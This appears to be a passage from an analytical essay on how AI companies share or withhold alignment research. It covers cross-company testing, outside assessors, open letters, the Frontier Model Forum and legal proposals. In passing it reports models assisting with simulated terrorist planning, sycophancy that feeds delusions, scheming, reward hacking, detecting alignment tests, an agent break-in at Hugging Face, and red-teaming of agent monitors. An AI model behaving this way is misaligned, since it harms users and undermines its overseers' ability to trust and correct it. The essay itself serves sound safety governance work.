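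Each company gave the other modest access, through the same interface that any paying developer can use and only to models already on sale. Each also relaxed some of the safety filters outside its models, because they would have blocked the tests. An outside group with permission and enough money could have done much the same.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A version of Claude invented unusual situations, played the people in them, and talked to each model at length. Another Claude model graded the conversations, usually without being told which model was being tested, and Anthropic's staff reviewed some by hand. The scores were averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

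Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned", but all of them sometimes behaved in worrying ways. OpenAI's o3 often behaved as well as Anthropic's best public models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much too willing to help simulated users with seriously harmful tasks, such as planning terrorist attacks, and a simple request was usually enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In the worst cases, a model first urged a deluded user to get help, then began encouraging the delusion a few turns later.

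OpenAI (2025) reported mixed results for Claude:

- Claude was very good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's. On one test of keeping a password secret, both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly.
- It resisted jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training, less well than o3 and o4-mini did.
- On questions meant to tempt a model into inventing facts, Claude refused to answer as much as 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and invented more.
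- On tests of scheming, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates. Claude Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned first than when it didn't.

Both companies warned against using these results to rank the models. Some of OpenAI's attacks came from people trying to break particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI reused them word for word on Claude. Those attacks may have missed weaknesses that only Claude has, which would make Claude look better than it is. Anthropic's scores depended heavily on the 250 situations it chose as starting points. OpenAI could quote Claude's reasoning in its report, while Anthropic had to leave out any test that relied on reading a model's private reasoning. OpenAI also launched GPT-5 after the testing and before the reports came out, so the OpenAI models tested were no longer its newest.

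I find the exercise more convincing as evidence of cooperation than as a safety check. Each company knew the other was about to publish a report on it, which gave both a reason to be polite. Still, Anthropic reported publicly that a competitor's model had often matched or beaten its own on alignment, and OpenAI let Anthropic publish quite damning examples from GPT-4.1. They also avoided a feud by agreeing to publish their criticisms on the same day.

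The scientific benefit is harder to judge. OpenAI wrote that most of the problems Anthropic found matched its existing priorities, so the tests mostly confirmed what it already knew. But it valued the stranger scenarios, including ones about whistleblowing and spirituality, which its usual tests didn't cover. Anthropic also released several of its testing tools for anyone to use, which may help more developers than an agreement between two companies can.

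Apollo Research gets to see things that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't show each other. Its *Scheming research* lists assessments, dated 5 February 2026, of a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, though Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of the Claude model. Apollo's staff can also read reasoning that companies hide from their customers. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* introduces Apollo's Bronson Schoen as someone who may have read as much of this reasoning as anyone in the world. Someone in his position can notice that two rivals have the same problem, but confidentiality limits what he can tell either company about the other.

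### Opening internal records

Companies also let assessors see how they reach their conclusions about safety. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk to be very low but not negligible that Anthropic's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR.

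OpenAI went further after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It let METR's investigators, including Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood, read the agents' reasoning and talk to Korbak on OpenAI's internal system. But OpenAI kept control of the investigation's scope and of what confidential material became public.

This was much deeper access than Anthropic had in 2025, though OpenAI gave it in unusual circumstances. The break-in was already public and had harmed another company, so OpenAI risked less by letting outsiders read the records and stood to benefit a good deal from a report that people would believe.

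The assessors who began work inside OpenAI in November have to examine the company when there is no single incident to explain, and this is proving more contentious. Apollo has a team of six there for four months. As Mowshowitz reports, it is to assess four claims:

1. Training did not encourage models to work against their developers.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
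4. People could detect the reasoning behind it.

In early December Apollo's head of research, Alexander Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI was not giving the access it had promised. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), he complained that OpenAI took the whole assessment to cover only one part of one model's training. If so, Apollo would struggle with the first claim, because it can't rule out that a stage of training it never saw encouraged something.

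Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. Chen said the assessors had the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including its transcripts and monitors. He added that they could talk to staff and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither identified a request OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell where the limit on access is. Nightingale, a safety nonprofit, said Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

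Meinke is also an author of the December paper on reinforcement learning, alongside a researcher from OpenAI. The paper came out the same week he was arguing with an OpenAI executive.

### Signing the same statements

The heads of rival companies had publicly agreed about AI risk before. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as Time reported. The 2026 statements differ in that so many ordinary employees signed them.

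In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude, and had threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk". Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their own leaders to stand with Anthropic and refuse to let the military use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* quotes a passage in which they accused the government of playing the companies off against each other. They thought this could work only while staff at each company were unsure what staff at the others would do.

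More than 160 people from Google and 40 from OpenAI had signed the letter by the time of that article. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* later counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. About half stayed anonymous. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. The letter is good evidence of solidarity across companies, but it concerned what governments may do with AI, and many signatories probably didn't work on alignment.

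"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, warned that AI companies might soon automate their own research and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't ask anybody to slow down yet.

The list grew quickly. The copy that akrolsmir (2026) posted in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 entries from the first day, some of them anonymous. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 a day later, Willison reported 1,324 in early August, and Wang reported 1,386 in October.

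Many of the people in this history signed it, including Hubinger, Leike, Carlsmith, Gao, Bashkansky, Schulman and Wang. So did Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later. Senior managers also signed, including Amodei, Pachocki, Chen and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group, found such agreement striking in an industry with "many bitter rivalries".

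Signing was fairly safe, however, because employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were agreeing with their bosses. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, but both companies endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The companies' support may be why less than a quarter of the first-day signatures were anonymous, compared with about half on the February letter, though the people who signed in February were also defying the Pentagon.

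They didn't all want the same thing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collected some of their comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking. Gao wanted a coordinated slowdown, while Schulman hoped the companies would design something voluntarily before the government stepped in.

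Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was evasive about how bad things were. He complained that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean either models that break into other companies or machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was as ambiguous as possible but considered this a strength, because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes other objections from critics outside the companies. Some asked why China would wait, or suspected large companies of trying to keep smaller ones out. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that the chief executives who signed could simply stop. According to the statement, however, competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. An employee's signature evidently doesn't reveal much about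 the employer's policy. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, complained that rival companies' talk was full of "doom".

### What share of employees signed?

Andrew Trask, whose count Mowshowitz reproduces, compared signatures on the evening of 28 July with the number of people LinkedIn listed at each company.

| | Share who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
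|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

Wang's guess was roughly twice as high, at 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier company employees. Later signatures explain only a little of the difference. For 1,386 people to make up 8 to 10 per cent, the companies would have to employ about 14,000 to 17,000 people in total, far fewer than LinkedIn lists for these three.

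The share depends heavily on whom you count as an employee of a frontier company. LinkedIn counts anyone who claims to work at a company, so its totals seem too high. It listed 5,567 people at Anthropic in July, while the company's own figure for the end of September was 5,300. Counting only technical staff would lower the total further and raise the share. Wang may have had a narrower count like this in mind, but I can't tell how the guess was made.

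The share of employees who signed is hardest to estimate for Google. The list gives most of these signatories' employer simply as "Google", and they include someone who works on security for media companies at Google Cloud. Trask compared all of them with a total of about 10,000, which is far too small for the whole of Google, so the resulting 1.9 per cent probably overstates the share at DeepMind. Google's parent company has nearly 200,000 employees, and the signatories make up about 0.1 per cent of them. Trask left out Meta, which raises the same problem.

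The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, because Anthropic supplied almost half of the first-day signatures with a much smaller workforce than OpenAI's. None of these figures shows what share of alignment researchers signed. The list includes recruiters and salespeople as well as the heads of several safety teams, and nobody has published the total number of alignment researchers.

### The exchange over capability limits

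On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The companies would need a common measure for such an agreement, and Pachocki suggested perplexity.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, then

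perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 64^(1/3), or 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197*. A base model has learned to predict text but has not had the later training that turns it into a product. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

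Kaplan's last objection is important for alignment. Reinforcement learning comes after the base model, so its effects don't show up in the base model's perplexity. A company that had reached the limit could keep making its products more capable by doing more reinforcement learning. Apollo and its co-authors are studying this kind of training because it can make misaligned traits more common, so a limit meant to make AI safer could lead companies to improve it in a riskier way.

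This looks like an ordinary scientific argument, in which one side proposes a measure and the other tests it on its own data and finds fault with it. The exchange took less than a week, and both companies released figures they could have kept private. A competitor could learn something from the figures about how good a model is, but not how to build one. Neither company had agreed to a limit.

### What makes cooperation possible?

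Most of these cases placed little burden on the companies. The position paper asked for measurements, the test exercise used models already on sale, and "Pacing the Frontier" asked the government to act later. The Hugging Face investigation was the most burdensome for the company involved, and it came after the damage was done.

A shared danger also helps rivals work together. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. In December eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, jointly urged organisations to replace older cryptography quickly, because everybody on the internet relies on it.

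Personal ties are harder to assess. Schulman has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the monitorability paper lists many authors who have since changed employers. But nearly everyone in this field has former colleagues at a rival company, including people who don't cooperate, so these ties can't explain much of the cooperation on their own. Anthropic's founders knew OpenAI's leaders very well, and that didn't make the companies less competitive.

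The case of monitorability helps separate these explanations. In 2025, researchers at competing companies could write about it together. In the summer of 2026, many of them were still in touch and worried about the same danger, but they were now discussing whether companies should avoid particular designs, which could limit what a company was able to sell. These contacts became part of the dispute over the three dismissals, though OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The friendships and the danger had changed much less than the subject's commercial value, so the cost to companies seems to me the best single guide to where cooperation stops.

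The public cases leave out several kinds of result that would be useful to a rival's alignment team:

- tests of a rival's models before release, while there is still time to retrain them
- the hidden reasoning of a rival's models
- model architectures, which Anthropic keeps even from METR
- details of training that would show where a bad trait came from
- practical fixes for faults such as reward hacking
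- failed experiments, and studies that a company's reviewers blocked.

Some of this may pass between companies privately, through friends or through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. But the best public example of direct cooperation, the 2025 test exercise, was designed to find faults, not to share ways of fixing them. Anthropic could show OpenAI that GPT-4.1 would help plan an attack, but OpenAI then had to work out for itself how to train a model that wouldn't.

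## What would make sharing easier?

The companies already have a private channel for exchanging safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in July 2023, partly to create such a channel. On 28 March 2025, the Forum announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all its members had signed an agreement to share information through it.

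### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum has tried out the agreement among six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It is voluntary and restricted to members, so it leaves out xAI, every Chinese developer, the universities and the independent safety organisations. It covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or tampered training data
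- threats, such as people trying to steal or manipulate a model
- dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

All of these are warnings. *On closed-door AI safety research* pointed out in 2025 that, judging by the public description, members had not promised to share ways of dealing with the problems, such as alignment techniques. A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* said members may use the information they receive to improve safeguards, do safety research, or generate training data that corrects a known fault. This lets a company develop its own fix from another's warning, but doesn't give it the other company's fix.

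Members of the Frontier Model Forum do seem to share some remedies in practice. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026, they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The Forum did not describe the protocols or say whether any concerned alignment. An alignment team could probably use the agreement, since the Forum counts anything that compromises a model's "intended functionality" as a weakness, and reward hacking does that.

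A private swap can work where publication would not. Suppose a company loses an advantage worth 3 when it gives a rival a good fix, and gains 5 when it gets one back. Neither company would publish its fix, but both would gain 2 by trading. Each would gain the full 5, however, by taking the other's fix and giving nothing. A voluntary agreement can't easily prevent this, because no member knows what the others are keeping back.

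The Forum's best-known use among outsiders is partly commercial. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three rivals were using it to detect distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. American officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs billions of dollars a year in lost profit. The companies also warn that copies may lack safeguards, which may well be true, but they have an obvious commercial reason to cooperate against someone who is taking customers from all of them.

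The Forum plans to bring in frontier companies that aren't members. It has also proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, modelled on the one that security teams use for software flaws. The scale rates how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). That should help companies that receive many reports decide which to read first, but there is no equivalent scale for alignment failures.

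### What competition law allows

Competition law forbids rival companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Exchanging information isn't automatically illegal, and in most cases an American court would consider its effect on the market. A list of jailbreaks reveals little about a company's prices. Launch dates, planned prices and computing budgets are much riskier to share. Alignment results fall in between, because a useful account of how to train away a fault may reveal how a company is training its next product.

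Two cases from the car industry show how cooperation on a public good can go wrong. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of using an agreement to share pollution-control technology to delay its installation. The carmakers settled without admitting this. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. They had met legally with Daimler to develop systems for cleaning diesel exhaust, but the three companies had also agreed not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required.

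By the same logic, AI companies can probably share a fix for deceptive behaviour fairly safely, but they probably can't safely agree to cap how much testing each of them does. A private agreement to slow down together would be riskier still, because it directly limits what the companies produce.

The Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers for about a year to settle the scope of its agreement, and has warned that legal ambiguity can undermine this kind of exchange. Congress could reduce the ambiguity by passing a law for alignment like the 2015 one that protected companies from antitrust claims when they exchanged signs of cyberattacks and defences against them. Alternatively, the Justice Department could tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a particular scheme. But companies might use the protection as cover for an agreement like the carmakers'.

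I doubt competition law is the main obstacle, though. It may explain why a company hesitates to send a result privately to two rivals, but not why the company won't post the result on its website, which requires no agreement with anyone.

### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Amodei wrote that assessors should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". At the end of the month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord on independent evaluation, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

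The companies were less generous in private negotiations. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, on 5 October both were still seeking strict control over publication because they worried that assessors would take trade secrets to their competitors. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some assessors had apparently progressed.

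Later that month Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access much like that of its own risk-assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that the company is developing:

- Assessors doing narrow investigations need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological risks, is at this level.
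- Assessors with more information can publish without approval. Anthropic may remove certain material, and they may object to this in public.
- METR has similar publication rights and can see far more.

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded assessor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic, and that a group of evaluators had called for assessors to have no such ties. OpenAI's first assessors started in November, and Apollo soon complained publicly about its access there.

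### Seeing research and publishing it

An assessor who can read a company's unpublished safety research can't necessarily share it. Suppose METR's staff at Anthropic learn of a method that reliably stops reward hacking. They might well, since UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the METR researchers as they would to colleagues working on alignment. METR could then report that Anthropic has the problem under control. But its publication rights, as reported, cover its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and don't clearly let it publish the method or explain it to OpenAI, where METR also works.

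Some of the precautions under discussion would make this harder. One was to stop anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but fewer people would be able to notice when one company has solved a problem the other is stuck on.

METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models shows that an assessor can reach its own conclusions while the public sees little of the evidence. Anthropic said the study was separate from its new programme for embedded assessors. METR had access to internal data and staff from mid-August to late October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report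 had understated the acceleration.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. Anthropic co-founder McCandlish said the company cut the details because they were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints the full statement.

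A company's commercial and safety reasons for withholding information may both be sincere, but a reader can't tell which one explains a particular omission. Assessors could label each omission as a trade secret, a danger or both. If most turned out to be purely commercial, the company would find it harder to defend them on safety grounds.

Embedded assessors can still spread some knowledge between companies. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, which one of its employees had carried out with someone from Redwood. Both exercises found new weaknesses. An organisation that has attacked one company's monitors has a better idea of what to try on another's, even if it reveals none of the first company's secrets.

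Assessors also need to keep their tests secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, according to staff at Google DeepMind. If that works more widely, assessors could reuse good tests at several companies without the tests becoming less useful.

### Access and protection for other researchers

Few academics will ever work at Anthropic. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that companies could let university researchers read their models' full reasoning under a nondisclosure agreement. This might also persuade some of them to stay in universities. The drawback is that doctoral students need to publish, and they can't use three years of work as a thesis if nobody is allowed to read it.

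The agreement would therefore have to settle publication rights before the work begins. OpenAI did this in a limited way for GPT-5. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), evaluators who independently tested the released version could publish without OpenAI's approval. A university might ask for more, such as the right to publish anything after 90 days unless the company persuades a neutral referee that the material is dangerous. Security researchers often give software companies a deadline of about that length.

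Other researchers test public models without any agreement with the companies. Terms of service commonly forbid bypassing a model's safeguards, which a safety test may require. Researchers who do so can lose their accounts and might face lawsuits. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor", under which companies would promise not to suspend or sue people who test models in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly.

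The US Justice Department adopted a similar policy for computer security in 2022, when it told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law. But companies can still close researchers' accounts or sue them, and someone studying whether a chatbot flatters deluded users may not count as a security researcher. A safe harbour would also need a way to recognise bad faith, because criminals can claim to be doing research. It would help outsiders publish their findings, but it wouldn't lead companies to share what they already know.

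### Quick research notes

Short, informal notes are the easiest of these ideas to try. OpenAI's alignment blog is one example, and METR's page of "rough/unpolished" updates is another. METR posted 20 notes there between August 2025 and mid-November 2026. In the earliest, two researchers repeated a Google DeepMind experiment on monitoring models' reasoning and found evidence that the method also worked on other companies' models. The latest note reports that recent models are getting better at telling alignment tests from tests of ability, often because something in the test looks fake. Anyone who designs alignment tests would want to know that quickly, and probably wouldn't mind a slightly rough write-up.

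Writing short notes won't save company researchers much time if a two-page note has to satisfy the same lawyers and communications staff as a conference paper. Those reviewers have a reason to be strict, because journalists may treat a tentative result as a firm one. Short notes also won't get a company to share results it is deliberately keeping from its competitors.

### Could the law require publication?

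A legal duty to publish would apply even to companies with commercial reasons to stay silent. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests requiring companies to publish safety research under certain conditions, perhaps with independent bodies deciding what they must release, but says this might be prohibitively hard to enforce.

A regulator can only demand documents that it knows about, not the results of an experiment that researchers never wrote up. A company could also describe its safety work as capabilities research. Or it could discourage staff from looking for problems that it would then have to reveal, which would be worse than secrecy because nobody would know about the problems.

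Medicine has a partial solution. Since 2007 American law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to register them near the start and to post the results, usually within a year of finishing. This lets anyone see which results are missing. But in 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found that sponsors had posted only about 41 per cent of the results on time. Alignment researchers have no such register. They run many small experiments, and a competitor could learn something from the titles alone.

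Legislators have so far chosen duties that are easier to check. California's SB 53 covers safety frameworks and serious incidents. Illinois' SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a proposal from Anthropic that goes further. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. A new system would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that developers couldn't pick the most lenient one.

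Under these rules, the public would learn much more about how dangerous a company's models are. But the rules would not require the company to share its methods with other researchers, so it could still keep a fix for reward hacking to itself. Badly written rules could even reduce sharing. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if discussing a weakness with other companies triggers a duty to report it to a regulator, companies will discuss less.

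A milder option is to let auditors read all of a company's safety research in confidence and certify that the company publishes a reasonable share. Deciding what share is reasonable would be difficult, but the auditors could start by publishing how many safety papers went to review last year and how many the company blocked, which would reveal no secrets.

### The 2026 code of norms

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a code of eight principles, called ECAISA. The code covers the evidence behind safety claims, but it doesn't certify that any AI system is safe. Among other things, researchers should have their results checked independently and keep a structured record of what remains uncertain. The code has four levels of disclosure, to allow for information hazards and commercial secrets, and a procedure for settling disputes about what is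 too dangerous to release.

Navaie tested the need for it on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Navaie alone rated the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. The measure also seems a little unfair to me, because other people usually replicate a result after it is published, too late for the original paper to cite them.

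I know of no company, conference or funder that has adopted the code, and Navaie presents it as a proposal that still needs validating. Adopting it alone would be unattractive, because a company that carefully documents every doubt about its model will look worse than a rival that doesn't, so Navaie treats adoption as a coordination problem. Funders and conferences could make the code a condition of grants and publication, but that would have little influence on a company that pays for its own research and posts it on its own website. The commercial exception is also a weakness, because a company could put most of its work at the most secretive level and still say that it follows the code.

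### How the proposals compare

Only two of these measures give a company much reason to share a result that is helping it beat its competitors. The Forum's exchange offers something in return, and a duty to publish would carry a penalty for withholding. Most of the others help people who already want to share, or let outsiders judge a company without learning its methods.

| Proposal | Obstacle | Who must agree | Tried by December 2026? |
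|---|---|---|---|
| Forum exchange | Rivals get nothing back for what they publish | Member companies | Yes, mostly for warnings |
| Clearer competition rules | Fear of antitrust claims | Legislators or regulators | For cybersecurity |
| Embedded assessors | Outsiders can't see internal work | Company and assessor | Yes, with disputes over access and redactions |
| Confidential access for academics | Universities lack access to the best models | Company and university | Mainly for specialist testers |
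| Safe harbour for testers | Fear of bans and lawsuits | Companies or legislators | Partly, for security research |
| Quick research notes | Lack of time and outlets | Company reviewers | Yes |
| Duty to publish research | Commercial reasons to withhold | Legislators | No, only narrower reporting duties |
| Code of norms | Claims that nobody has checked | Companies, funders and conferences | No known adopter |
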